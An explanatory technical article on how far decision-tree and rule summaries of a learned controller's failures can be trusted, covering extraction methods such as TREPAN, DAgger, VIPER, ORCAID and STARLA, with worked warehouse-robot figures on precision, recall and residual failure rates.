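# How far tree and rule summaries of a learned policy's failures can be trusted

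## What is a rule summary of a policy's failures, and what is it used for?

A rule summary of a policy's failures describes the situations in which a learned controller tends to fail, usually as a small decision tree or a short list of if-then rules such as "if the load is heavy and the floor is wet, expect a failure". Engineers write these summaries for robots, vehicles and game-playing programs controlled by neural networks, because nobody can read the decisions off a network's weights, and a safety team can't see what several hundred crashes have in common from a log alone. People use the summaries to decide what to test, when a human should take over, and whether the system may operate at all.

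### Policies, episodes and failures

A policy is the learned function that chooses an action from what the system observes. A state describes the situation at one moment. In Cart-Pole, a standard benchmark in which a cart has to keep a pole upright by moving along a short track, the state consists of four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The policy uses these numbers to choose whether to push the cart left or right. The push changes the state, and the policy chooses again until the pole falls, the cart leaves the track or time runs out. An episode is one such run from start to finish.

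What counts as a failure depends on what people require of the system. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) define it as any violation of the system's specification. In *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2022) distinguish functional faults from reward faults. In their example of a car that earns reward for driving faster than 60 miles per hour, a collision is a functional fault, while driving the whole trip at 25 miles per hour is a reward fault because the car stays safe but earns too little. Unsafe driving can even increase reward, since a car that ignores stop signs arrives sooner and may collect more. A summary of low-reward episodes therefore describes different situations from a summary of collisions, and a reader needs to know which kind of failure is being summarized.

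The failure region is the set of states or starting conditions in which the policy fails, under the chosen definition of failure. A rule summary approximates that region with a few conditions that a person can read and check.

### From a tree to a rule

A decision tree is a branching series of questions about a case. The root holds the whole dataset, each branch node splits its share of the data by one feature and one cut-off, and each leaf gives a prediction for the cases that reach it (Smith, Holder and colleagues, 2023, *Detecting algorithmic bias in medical-AI models using conformal trees*).

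For example, a hypothetical warehouse robot carries goods between shelves. The root of its tree tests whether the load is heavy. If it is not, the path ends in a leaf marked "succeed". If it is, the next node tests whether the floor is wet, and the path ends in "fail" for a wet floor or "succeed" for a dry one. Joining the conditions along the path to "fail" with "and" gives the rule "if the load is heavy and the floor is wet, the episode fails". Every path that ends in "fail" yields one such rule, called a failure rule.

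When the features are numbers, each leaf covers a box in the space of possible states (Bewley and Lawry, 2021, *TRIPLETREE*). Real failure regions may have other shapes. For example, the combinations of weight and speed at which a robot slips may form a curved region, and a short rule will then include some safe cases and miss some dangerous ones.

The engineer also has to choose how to label each leaf. Smith and colleagues describe the usual convention, which is to label a leaf with the most common class among its cases. A leaf where 40% of episodes fail would then be labeled "succeed", even though 40% may be far above the robot's usual failure rate. An engineer who wants a warning in such cases has to lower the threshold for labeling a leaf "fail", or give failures more weight when fitting the tree.

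Zolfagharian and colleagues report an example from Cart-Pole. Their method, STARLA, groups states together if the policy's estimates of future reward for each action are similar across them, then learns which groups appear in failing episodes. One of its rules predicts a failure if an episode contains states from two particular groups and none from a third. In the two groups that must be present, the cart is near the right-hand border and the pole leans strongly to the right, so catching the pole means pushing the cart over the border. In the group that must be absent, the cart is further from the border and the pole leans less, so the policy still has room to recover.

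The warehouse rule can be applied before the robot sets off, because the load and floor are already known. The Cart-Pole rule depends on states that the system passes through during an episode. A live monitor can check that a group has not appeared so far, but nobody can confirm that it is absent from the episode until the episode is over.

### Predicting actions and predicting outcomes

A failure rule predicts how an episode will end, which depends on the environment as well as on the policy. It can look the same on the page as a policy surrogate, which is a simple model fitted to predict the actions of a more complex policy. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) gives the standard example of a policy surrogate. Its algorithm, VIPER, trains a decision tree to copy a neural policy's choices. The usual score for such a tree is fidelity,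 the share of inputs on which it gives the same output as the network.

Bewley and Lawry give both kinds of statement for a vehicle on a straight road with a wall at each end. One rule from their tree is about action. The vehicle accelerates to the right when its position is between 1.1 and 1.32 and its speed is between 0.021 and 0.045. Another is about value, which is the reward expected from a state onwards under the policy. The predicted value would fall to 0.3 or less if the position were at least 2.64 and the speed at least 0.024, which puts the vehicle close to the right-hand wall and moving towards it. The first rule would help someone anticipate the vehicle's next move, but only the second relates to how well the policy is doing.

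An overseer cannot simply work out one from the other. On this road, Bewley and Lawry found regions where the action stayed the same but value varied a good deal. A tree grown only to predict actions gains nothing by dividing such a region, so it puts high-value and low-value states in the same leaf. They call a policy-only model "insufficient" for many reasonable questions about performance. In their second experiment, on a simulated lunar lander, the policy was the highest-scoring one in a public collection, yet the tree's predictions of value and movement showed that it did better when it approached from the left. From the right, the lander took a wider path and sometimes missed the landing zone, then had to shuffle along the ground into position.

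By contrast, an overseer can learn from a failure rule that the robot does badly with heavy loads on wet floors, but not what it does there, which action caused the failure, or whether another policy would have done better. The idea also applies outside robotics. Smith and colleagues fit trees to the errors of a model that predicts sepsis to find groups of patients for whom it performs poorly, so that clinicians can judge whether to use it for a given type of patient.

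Trees can also describe risk directly. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a tree to sort states into risk categories, as a first explanation of why a state may be safety-critical. The method starts from a mathematical model of the environment, and the tree classifies every state in that model exactly. Rules learned from observed episodes don't have this guarantee, because the episodes cover only part of what can happen.

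### The warehouse robot in numbers

Suppose the invented robot runs 100,000 episodes and fails in 1,000 of them. The rule "heavy load and wet floor" flags 1,500 episodes, of which 600 fail. The other cells follow by subtraction.

| | Episode fails | Episode succeeds | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Rule flags the episode | 600 | 900 | 1,500 |
| Rule does not flag it | 400 | 98,100 | 98,500 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

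The base rate, the share of all episodes that fail, is 1,000 out of 100,000, or 1%. Precision, the share of flagged episodes that fail, is 600 out of 1,500, or 40%. Recall, the share of all failures that the rule flags, is 600 out of 1,000, or 60%. The residual failure rate, the share of unflagged episodes that fail, is 400 out of 98,500, or about 0.4%.

The residual failure rate also follows from three other quantities:

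residual failure rate = base rate × (1 − recall) ÷ (1 − share of episodes flagged)

Here that is 0.01 × 0.4 ÷ 0.985, which again gives about 0.4%. When a rule flags only a small part of all episodes, the divisor is close to one, so the residual rate is roughly the base rate multiplied by the share of failures missed. The formula does not include precision. These figures describe one rule on one set of episodes. They may shift when failures are rarer or conditions change, and a second extraction might produce a different rule. Stability is the degree to which repeated extractions give the same rules.

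The table contains two kinds of error. The 900 flagged episodes that would have gone well are false alarms, which waste human time and interrupt work. The 400 unflagged failures reduce safety. In *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022) use the same distinction to define three measures for monitors that watch a perception system: safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost. If every failure counts equally and every alarm prevents the failure it predicts, the robot's rule has a safety gain of 600 per 100,000 episodes and a residual hazard of 400. The availability cost is 900 if each false alarm counts as one lost episode.

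Real failures differ in severity. Guerin and colleagues point out that overlooking a pedestrian on the pavement is less hazardous than other errors a vehicle can make. If the 600 flagged failures were dropped boxes and the 400 missed ones were collisions with staff, a recall of 60% would make the rule look much better than it is.

### Four decisions

A rule summary can guide testing and retraining. A tester who runs 1,500 of the robot's episodes at random can expect about 15 failures. Running the same number inside the region the rule flags should produce about 600, so the rule helps testers find failures even though most flagged episodes go well. Zolfagharian and colleagues propose using such failing episodes, with the rules as a guide, to retrain the policy.

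Low precision is normal in this kind of work. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) that used time to collision, relative distance and relative speed to predict which encounters between a simulated car and other traffic would lead to failure. Its precision ranged from 0.12 to 0.41 across scenarios, and its recall from 0.64 to 0.86, except in one scenario where recall was 0.31. At a precision of 0.12, about seven in eight flagged encounters do not lead to failure. In simulation, these false alarms mostly waste computing time. Missed failures cause harm later if a team tests only the kinds of encounters the rule flags and never finds the rest.

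**When to hand control to a human.** Zolfagharian and colleagues also suggest monitoring the system's state during operation and triggering corrective measures when it enters a dangerous group. If the corrective measure is a handover to an operator, the warehouse robot would make 1,500 handovers, 900 of them needless. At two minutes each, the needless ones alone would take up 30 hours of operators' time. Operators would get no warning of the 400 missed failures, and a warning that came too late to act on would help little more.

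How readily a monitor should raise an alarm depends on how serious a failure would be. The monitor in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) uses two numerical scores instead of rules, one for unfamiliar observations and one for uncertainty in the robot's actions. When an alarm required both scores to be high, the monitor raised fewer false alarms and still predicted 91% of failures. It caught more failures and warned earlier when either score was enough, but it also raised more false alarms. The paper recommends the either-score setting where failures could endanger people or damage expensive equipment.

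**Whether to deploy outside the flagged region.** Here the warehouse manager keeps the robot away from heavy loads on wet floors and lets it work unsupervised everywhere else. The manager is now also using the rule to decide where the robot is safe enough to run. That decision depends on the residual failure rate, which is about one failure in every 246 episodes. This is less than half the original rate and may be acceptable if failures mean dropped boxes, but it would hardly be acceptable if they mean injuries.

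Safety engineers call the permitted side of such a boundary the operational design domain, meaning the set of conditions under which a system is meant to work. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, trace the idea from road vehicles to aviation and warn that a monitor of these conditions may miss failures inside the boundary. Experts have traditionally written the conditions by hand, according to *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026), which argues for deriving them from data. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) uses decision trees to update the domain's limits as operating data come in.

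A recent restriction in California shows how much the choice of boundary matters. Paoletto (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from all freeways on November 11, 2026. The department cited repeated entries into active construction zones, including one in which three cars drove into a closure on Highway 101. The cars may still use surface streets, according to Inquisitr's *Waymo suspends freeway operations across its markets* (2026). The ban covers far more than the failures behind it, since most freeway driving involves no construction zone. The company therefore loses a good deal of trouble-free service, but "no freeways" is easy to check before a trip begins. The ban also doesn't cover construction zones on surface streets.

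A rule summary may also be used to decide whether to approve a system, with the approver inspecting only the surrogate. A readable tree is appealing for this purpose. Approval can be a legal requirement. For example, California DMV rules bar a manufacturer from deploying an autonomous vehicle on public roads, outside of testing, until the department has approved its application. In *Interpretable Local Tree Surrogate Policies*, Mern, Krishnan and colleagues (2021) offer their trees as a remedy for the distrust that limits neural policies to low-impact tasks such as video games.

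The value of inspecting a tree depends on whether the tree or the network will be deployed. VIPER's tree is itself a policy, so an operator can deploy it in place of the network, and an approver who reads the tree has then read the controller. If the network is deployed instead, the approver has read only an approximation of it and has not reviewed what the network does in states where the two choose different actions. The warehouse table counts outcomes, so it does not show how often a surrogate matches the network. Zolfagharian and colleagues regard their failure rules as necessary information for a risk analysis, but acknowledge that rules extracted from the failures they detected are "not sufficient" to evaluate the risk of deployment.

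## How are trees and rules extracted from a neural policy?

Most extraction methods treat the network as a black box. The engineer runs the policy, records which action it takes in many different states, and fits a small tree, called a policy surrogate, to the record. To get failure rules, the engineer fits a tree in the same way but labels each case with its outcome instead of the policy's action.

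### Growing a tree from the policy's choices

The engineer first collects states, usually by letting the policy run in a simulator and saving the states it passes through. Each state then goes to the network, which returns an action. Suppose the warehouse robot's network chooses between braking and keeping its speed, and the engineer has ten recorded states:

| | Faster than 1 m/s | 1 m/s or slower |
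|---|---|---|
| Load over 20 kg | 4 states, all "brake" | 1 state, "keep speed" |
| Load of 20 kg or less | 2 states, both "keep speed" | 3 states, all "keep speed" |

The tree-growing algorithm now looks for the question that best separates the two actions. CART, the standard algorithm and the one inside VIPER, tries each feature with each possible cut-off and usually scores the resulting groups with the Gini index, a measure of how mixed a group is:

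Gini index = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + …)

Here p₁ is the share of the group with the first action, p₂ the share with the second, and so on. A group with only one action scores 0, and an even mix of two actions scores 0.5. The ten states together, with four "brake" and six "keep speed", score 1 − (0.4² + 0.6²) = 0.48.

Splitting by load puts five states on each side. The heavy group has four "brake" and one "keep speed", so it scores 1 − (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.32. The light group scores 0. Weighting each group by its share of the states gives 0.5 × 0.32 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.16. Splitting by speed gives a group of six fast states that scores 0.44 and a group of four slow states that scores 0, for a weighted average of 0.27. The load split has the lower score, so the algorithm puts it at the root. It then repeats the search inside the heavy group, where a split by speed separates the actions completely. The only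 path that ends in "brake" gives the rule "if the load is over 20 kg and the speed is over 1 m/s, the robot brakes".

CART takes the best split available at each node and doesn't check whether a worse first split would have led to a smaller tree. In this example both orders give three leaves, but in a large tree the order can matter a good deal.

Real data seldom separate neatly by action, so a tree that grows until every leaf contains a single action will fit chance patterns in the sample. To prevent this, engineers limit the tree's depth or require a minimum number of cases in each leaf. They may also let the tree grow large and then prune it, cutting off branches that do not improve predictions on data held back from training. All of these methods tend to drop rare situations first, because a branch that covers three states in a thousand hardly changes the average score.

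### TREPAN and the network as an oracle

Extraction by querying goes back to the mid-1990s, when Craven and Shavlik presented the TREPAN algorithm in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. Ordinary tree learners have less data at deeper nodes because every split divides the remaining cases, so they may choose the lowest splits from only a few examples. TREPAN avoids this by generating new inputs and using the network as an oracle, which can label any input. At a node for heavy loads and high speeds, for example, it would generate inputs that meet both conditions and pass them to the network. In the experiments, it considered at least 1,000 cases before choosing each split.

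TREPAN also has its own order of growth. It next expands the node with the highest value of

reach × (1 − fidelity)

where reach is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at the node, and fidelity is estimated for those inputs alone. A node that 30% of inputs reach, with fidelity of 0.9, scores 0.03. A node that 2% of inputs reach, with fidelity of 0.5, scores only 0.01 and has to wait, although the tree is wrong there half the time. Craven and Shavlik stopped at 15 internal nodes, and under a limit like that the second node may never get its turn.

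On four classification problems, TREPAN's trees agreed with the networks they were extracted from on 85.7% (a DNA task) to 95.9% (congressional voting records) of test cases. TREPAN kept the trees small partly by allowing questions such as "do at least two of these three conditions hold?" One such question can replace several ordinary branches, but it takes more effort to read.

Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, then applied TREPAN to a policy network that Crites and Barto had trained to decide whether an elevator car should stop or continue in a simulated ten-story building with four cars. Craven recorded 16,623 of the network's decisions over 30 simulated hours of downward traffic and extracted a tree with four internal nodes, whose tests contained 14 references to features in total. The tree chose the same action as the network in 89.4%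 of states under downward traffic, 90.8% with traffic in both directions, and 91.9% when the upward traffic was doubled.

Most of the disagreements fell in states where the network assigned about equal value to stopping and continuing, and Craven suggested adding a third label, "either", for these states. Because the two actions were so close in value, 10% disagreement is less worrying than it sounds. However, the test states all came from runs in which the network controlled the car, so the scores do not measure how well the tree would have run the elevators by itself.

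Other methods read the network's internals. These are called "decompositional", while methods that only query the network, such as TREPAN, are called "pedagogical". Two earlier decompositional methods, DeepRED and REM-D, work backwards from the output and replace each condition on one layer with rules about the layer before it. If a rule has three conditions and ten rules can replace each of them, one replacement step produces 1,000 combinations, and running time grows exponentially. *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik, 2021) introduces ECLAIRE, which derives rules from each hidden layer separately and replaces all of a rule's conditions together, keeping running time polynomial. Decompositional methods can use patterns that the network has already learned in its middle layers, which TREPAN can't, but TREPAN works on any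 model that returns an output. ECLAIRE also fits its rules to activations recorded on a sample of inputs, so an engineer with full access to the weights still has to decide which inputs to sample.

### Why a fixed set of states is not enough

A surrogate policy's mistakes can lead to further mistakes, whereas a classifier's mistake on one case does not affect the next. A wrong action changes the state of the system, possibly to one that the network never reached. The training data then contain nothing like that state, so the surrogate is more likely to go wrong again.

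Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain how quickly such errors can add up. Suppose a surrogate errs with probability ε in the states the expert visits, and an episode lasts T steps. If errors didn't affect later steps, the expected number of errors would be Tε. But an early error can lead to errors at every later step, so the expected number can be as high as T²ε. For a surrogate that errs once in 1,000 states and an episode of 100 steps, the expected number would be 0.1 without these later effects and up to 10 with them. The higher figure is a worst case, and many systems recover from a single wrong action.

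In a racing game, a simple controller learned to steer from a human's laps. More laps did not reduce how often the kart fell off the track, because the laps were all much alike and gave no examples of recovery. In a Super Mario game, the expert always jumped well before an obstacle, so the controller trained to copy it never saw how to get unstuck and often stayed pressed against one.

Their remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. With a neural policy as the expert, the loop runs as follows:

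1. Run the network and record each state with the action it chooses.
2. Fit a surrogate to these records.
3. Let the surrogate control the system, and record the states it reaches.
4. Query the network for the action it would have chosen in each of those states.
5. Add the new pairs to all the earlier ones, fit a new surrogate and go back to step 3.

After a set number of rounds, the engineer keeps the surrogate that performs best in validation. In the racing game, the kart stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds, each with one lap of data.

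In theory, DAgger replaces the T²ε limit with one proportional to uTε, where u is the largest loss that a single wrong action can cause if the expert takes over straight afterwards. The improvement is large when the expert can recover within a few steps, because u is then small, but it disappears if one wrong action can end the episode, because u may then be as large as T. The proof also needs a learning method with mathematical properties that decision trees lack, as *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* acknowledges, so DAgger is a sensible procedure for trees but has no guarantee.

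### VIPER: weighting states by the cost of a mistake

DAgger treats every disagreement alike, although a wrong action matters far more in some states than in others. VIPER keeps the loop but gives each recorded state a weight:

weight(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and then following the network's policy. V(s) is the expected total reward if the network also chooses the first action. The weight is therefore the expected reward lost by taking the worst possible action in that state. Suppose the warehouse robot's expected reward in an empty aisle is 100, or 99 after its worst action there. The weight is 1. If its expected reward near a shelf is also 100, but only 20 after its worst action, the weight is 80. VIPER redraws the training set with probabilities proportional to these weights, so each draw is 80 times as likely to pick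 the state near the shelf as the one in the empty aisle. CART then grows a tree on the new set.

On Pong, the video tennis game, VIPER produced much smaller trees than DAgger without the weights. VIPER needed 769 nodes for a perfect score of 21, while DAgger needed 7,967. For a score of 20, VIPER needed only 127 nodes, about a sixth of what it needed for 21.

Even the smaller trees can be too big to read. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that people can't work through a deep VIPER tree, although a computer can always find the rule behind its action. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) notes that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance.

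The weighting has drawbacks. A tree may often be wrong about states where a mistake has little effect on future reward, which hardly affects its score but would mislead someone trying to predict the robot's next move. The weights also usually come from the network's own estimates of future reward. If the network fails in a situation because it underestimates the danger there, the weight will be too low as well, and the tree will have little detail where an overseer needs it. When a network supplies only action probabilities, VIPER uses their logarithms in place of Q, so the weight reflects how strongly the network prefers some actions over others.

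The formula is also easiest to apply when the policy chooses from a short list of actions. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* classifies VIPER as a method only for such policies, but the VIPER paper includes one tree extracted for a simulated running robot with continuous actions. The tree earned 4,014 points, compared with the network's 4,189, but had 9,757 nodes.

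### ORCAID: slanted splits and formulas in the leaves

Many robots need actions that vary continuously, such as the torque applied at a joint. A tree with one fixed action per leaf needs a great many leaves to imitate a policy that produces such actions. *ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, July 2026) presents a method designed for these policies.

An ordinary split tests one feature, so the tree must approximate a diagonal boundary with a staircase of splits. ORCAID tests whether a weighted sum of several features exceeds a threshold, so a single split can follow the diagonal. Each leaf contains a linear formula for the action. On Mountain Car, a benchmark in which a car must build momentum to climb out of a valley, two rules matched the network's performance. One sets the acceleration to 0.8x + 0.4 and the other to 0.6x − 0.5v − 0.9, where x is the car's position and v its velocity.

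The method has four main stages:

- **Sampling.** ORCAID runs the network, groups the visited states into clusters and creates new states by adding random noise to the cluster centers. It then queries the network for its action in each new state. Clustering keeps common situations, such as the start of an episode, from dominating the data.
- **Splitting.** The Gini index suits a choice among separate actions, so ORCAID uses prediction error instead. It fits linear formulas on both sides of a candidate cut and looks for the cut with the lowest mean squared error, starting from random cuts and refining the best one if its error is still too high.
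- **Merging.** If one formula can serve two neighboring regions with little or no loss of accuracy, ORCAID joins them and simplifies the conditions.
- **DAgger.** The surrogate then controls the system, and ORCAID adds states where its action differs strongly from the network's.

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues compared ORCAID with three baselines, each combined with DAgger: an ordinary decision tree, Cubist and RuleFit. Cubist produces rules with linear formulas but tests one feature at a time, and RuleFit combines many rules in a single linear model. Each cell below gives the surrogate's return as a percentage of the network's, then its mean squared error on test states in thousandths, then its size, measured as the total number of conditions and numerical coefficients.

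| Task | ORCAID | Decision tree | Cubist | RuleFit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 98 / 17 / 24 | 99 / 20 / 185 | 97 / 22 / 49 | 82 / 36 / 61 |
| Pendulum | 92 / 24 / 59 | 93 / 37 / 1,625 | 95 / 21 / 250 | 60 / 104 / 43 |
| Lunar Lander | 90 / 71 / 316 | 39 / 102 / 4,099 | 88 / 64 / 1,161 | 79 / 100 / 137 |
| Inverted Pendulum | 84 / 15 / 19 | 85 / 7 / 848 | 82 / 8 / 27 | 78 / 13 / 61 |
| Inverted Double Pendulum | 103 / 12 / 146 | 5 / 42 / 4,147 | 69 / 12 / 1,595 | 7 / 43 / 94 |
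| Reacher | 80 / 3 / 457 | 56 / 7 / 3,328 | 81 / 2 / 4,820 | 42 / 8 / 212 |
| Swimmer | 90 / 59 / 62 | 95 / 58 / 2,384 | 101 / 36 / 2,761 | 87 / 65 / 109 |
| Hopper | 89 / 51 / 720 | 17 / 56 / 4,238 | 86 / 46 / 850 | 85 / 77 / 287 |
| Half Cheetah | 78 / 51 / 3,215 | 47 / 72 / 6,032 | 85 / 42 / 7,500 | 46 / 81 / 721 |

ORCAID had far higher returns than the ordinary trees on five tasks. The trees had slightly higher returns on the other four, but they were roughly 8 to 45 times as large. RuleFit's models were smaller than ORCAID's on six tasks but had lower returns on all nine. ORCAID's clear advantage over Cubist is size, since its models were smaller on every task. Cubist had lower error on seven tasks and tied on an eighth, so the paper's general claim that ORCAID represents the policy more accurately than the baselines does not hold against Cubist. For Half Cheetah, another table in the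 paper gives ORCAID's return as 84%, with the same error and size.

On the double pendulum, ORCAID and Cubist had the same average error, but one kept all of the network's return and the other lost almost a third, because small deviations can upset the balance. Without DAgger, Swimmer's return fell from 90% to 72% at the chosen depth, while Pendulum's did not change.

A small model can still be hard to read. One ORCAID model for Swimmer, a simulated swimmer with joints, has only one split, but that split uses a weighted sum of five angles and velocities. The model for Half Cheetah has more than 3,000 conditions and coefficients, too many to check by hand.

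A rough surrogate can still help testers. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues took rules from their surrogates, mirrored them to cover the symmetrical situation, and made the network follow the mirrored rules there. If return went up, the network had been choosing badly in those states. On several tasks, surrogates with a single split were often enough to find such a weakness.

### States the policy seldom visits

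ORCAID samples near the states that the network visits because random sampling of the whole state space becomes impractical as the number of features grows. The noise that spreads the samples had a standard deviation of 15% of each feature's range on five of the nine tasks but only 1% on Half Cheetah, so the samples there stayed very close to the recorded runs. Cutting the number of clusters from 100 to 5 on Swimmer lowered return from 90% to 70%, which the authors attribute to missing parts of the runs.

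In the warehouse, heavy loads on wet floors make up 1.5% of episodes. If the engineer saves one state from each of 1,000 episodes, about 15 will come from that situation. With a minimum of 20 cases per leaf, the tree can't give it a leaf of its own. The tree will still predict an action there, since every state falls into some leaf, but the printed rule doesn't show how few examples support the prediction. The engineer can partly fix this by printing the number of training states next to each rule.

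VIPER's weights can make a rare state count for more, but only if the state is in the dataset. DAgger adds states that the surrogate reaches through its own mistakes. These may be quite different from the states where the network fails, for instance after a sensor fault that never occurred in the simulator.

Engineers can also query the network about states that nobody has observed, but Craven found that fidelity depends on how these artificial inputs are chosen. When TREPAN drew them evenly from the whole input space, fidelity was considerably worse on three of six classification problems. On one of these, a telephone dataset, TREPAN did better with no artificial inputs. The dataset's features depended on one another in ways that the generator ignored, so many of the generated cases were misleading. A generator for the warehouse could similarly pair a 40 kg load with an empty carrier.

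Mern and colleagues build trees that are narrower by design. Each branch is a sequence of actions the policy may take from one starting state, with an estimate of how likely that sequence is. An operator about to approve an action can see what would probably follow. But the tree covers only futures that occurred in simulations from that state, and it stops growing along branches that too few simulated runs reach.

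The network returns an action immediately, so even many queries take little time. Labels for failure rules take longer to collect because someone has to run each episode to its end, in simulation or on the real robot.

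## How well do rules learned from observed failures predict failures?

Learning failure rules requires examples of failure, and a reasonably good policy provides few. Testers can search for failing episodes instead of waiting for them, then fit a tree to the failures they find. STARLA, which produced the Cart-Pole rule about the cart near the right-hand border, works this way. Its rules have precision and recall above 90%, but those scores come from an artificial mixture of failing and passing episodes. Rules for systems that work from camera images have usually done less well, partly because suitable features for building the rules are hard to find.

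### How STARLA finds failures and learns rules

Zolfagharian and colleagues tested one policy for Cart-Pole and one for Mountain Car. In Cart-Pole they counted an episode as a failure only if the cart crossed the edge of the track, so an episode that ended with a fallen pole counted as a pass. In their version of Mountain Car, the car failed if it crossed the left-hand border.

STARLA first groups states by the policy's estimates of future reward, Q(s, a). Two states belong to the same group if, for every action a,

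⌈Q(s₁, a) ÷ d⌉ = ⌈Q(s₂, a) ÷ d⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number and d sets how coarse the groups are. With d = 1, a state with estimates of 40.2 for "left" and 38.5 for "right" belongs with one that has 40.9 and 38.1, since both round up to 41 and 39. This setting reduced about 250,000 recorded Cart-Pole states to 1,035 groups.

A genetic algorithm then searches for failing episodes. It starts from 1,500 ordinary runs with random starting states and makes new episodes by crossover and mutation. Crossover cuts two episodes at states from the same group and joins the beginning of one to the end of the other. Mutation slightly changes a single state, for example the angle of the pole, and lets the policy continue from there. The algorithm favors episodes with low reward, those where the policy's top two actions were nearly tied, and those that a random forest rates as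 likely failures. After at most ten generations, the testers run the candidates in the simulator and keep those that fail.

The search found more failures than random testing in the same number of executed episodes. In Cart-Pole, it found an average of 2,367 failures in 5,441 episodes, compared with 1,789 for random testing. In Mountain Car, it found 466 in 2,948, compared with 390. These policies fail in about 33% and 13% of random runs, respectively, and Zolfagharian and colleagues expect real systems to fail far less often.

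To learn rules, the researchers turn each episode into a row of zeros and ones, with one column per group of states. A column contains 1 if the episode includes any state from that group. A decision tree then predicts from the row whether the episode failed. The row leaves out the order in which the groups appeared. They also tried sequences of groups, which improved accuracy only slightly.

They repeated the whole procedure for 20 runs of the search. The median scores were:

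| | Precision | Recall |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cart-Pole | 98.75% | 98.90% |
| Mountain Car | 96.25% | 93% |

### What STARLA's scores measure

Half of the episodes used for these scores were failures, all found by the search, and half were passes, all from random runs. Zolfagharian and colleagues scored the trees by cross-validation. They split the episodes into several parts, fitted a tree to all but one part, tested it on the part left out, and repeated this until every part had been used for testing. The test episodes therefore came from the same pool as the training episodes.

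In a pool where half the episodes are failures, a rule that flags every episode has a precision of 50%. If failures were rarer in use, the tree's precision would be lower, even if it misclassified the same fractions of failures and successes.

The design also leaves open what the tree has learned. Since the search produced every failure and none of the passes, a tree could score well partly by recognizing episodes that came from the search. This is an inference from the design, but several details make it plausible:

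- The search's random forest uses the same columns as the tree. An episode that looks like a failure in those columns is more likely to survive the search, so failures that the columns describe badly are probably underrepresented.
- When the policy chose a different action from the one in a candidate episode, the testers replaced the state it observed with the one from the candidate. The replacements were usually close to the originals, but the random runs contain none.
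- Crossover builds new episodes from pieces of old ones. Cross-validation can put one such episode in the training data and a close relative in the test data, which makes the test easier.

A test using only failures and passes from random runs would show how much this matters. The 1,789 failures from random testing in Cart-Pole would be enough for such a test.

The random forest's results suggest that the groups contain information about failure. For Cart-Pole, its data consisted of 1,500 random runs and 611 episodes from the policy's training, and 733 of these 2,111 episodes failed. If the random runs failed at the usual rate of about a third, they supplied roughly 490 of the failures, so the forest couldn't have separated failures from passes by source alone. It classified about 97% of the held-out test episodes correctly. The paper also reports 97% recall, but recall equals accuracy in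 every row of its results, which suggests that recall is averaged over failing and passing episodes. Recall for failures alone may therefore be lower. The forest's accuracy also doesn't show how accurate a single readable tree would be.

The forest's accuracy depended heavily on group size. It was 77% with four large groups but fell to 63% with 195,073 very small ones, about what the forest would get by predicting "pass" every time.

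Timing also limits what the scores show, because the tree receives the row for a complete episode, including the last states before the cart crosses the border. A group of states right at the border would predict failure very well but leave no time to act. The scores therefore apply to finished episodes, not to live monitoring. The paper's warning that the rules are not enough to judge the risk of deployment is well founded.

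### Rules about scenes, captions and images

A tree for Cart-Pole can use four physical measurements, but a camera image has no such short description. Researchers can avoid this difficulty by generating the images themselves, because they then know what is in each scene. In *A Programmatic and Semantic Approach to Explaining and Debugging Neural Network Based Object Detectors*, Kim, Pasareanu and colleagues (2019) wrote short programs that describe a range of driving scenes and rendered the scenes in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. They tested a network that locates cars in images, and counted an image as incorrect if the network missed too many cars or reported too many that were not there.

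Kim and colleagues learned rules from 950 images for each of four scenarios. The rules could refer to the weather, the time of day, and the model, color, position and heading of each car. They used decision trees and anchors, a method that starts from one example and looks for conditions under which a model's prediction rarely changes. They tried each method with and without information from inside the network, which gave four variants.

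They then generated 500 new images that met each failure rule and counted the incorrect ones. The last column gives the best of the four variants.

| Scenario | Incorrect without a rule | Incorrect with a rule from an ordinary tree | Incorrect with the best rule |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A car cuts across a traffic island | 34.7% | 70.3% | 87.2% |
| One car hides another at a junction | 27.7% | 41.8% | 44.9% |
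| Three cars merge in the glare of the sun | 38.3% | 50.6% | 83.4% |
| The nearest car suddenly changes lanes | 10.4% | 37.5% | 57.3% |

The rule with the 87.2% failure rate requires the other car to be a particular model, within 8.84 meters, and in a certain part of the road. A tester who generates 500 images with this rule gets 436 failures, compared with about 174 without it.

These percentages are precision scores. On the separate test images, the failure rules had very low recall, in some cases zero. A rule about one model of car at close range can be right nearly every time it applies and still miss most failures. Such a rule is no evidence that the network works in other scenes.

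Kim and colleagues also learned rules that predict success, which are more useful for deciding where a system may run. In the traffic-island scenario, the best one required the other car to be more than about 11 meters away. The network was still wrong in 10.6% of the test images that met this condition. For the best success rules in the other scenarios, it was wrong in between 4% and 21% of images.

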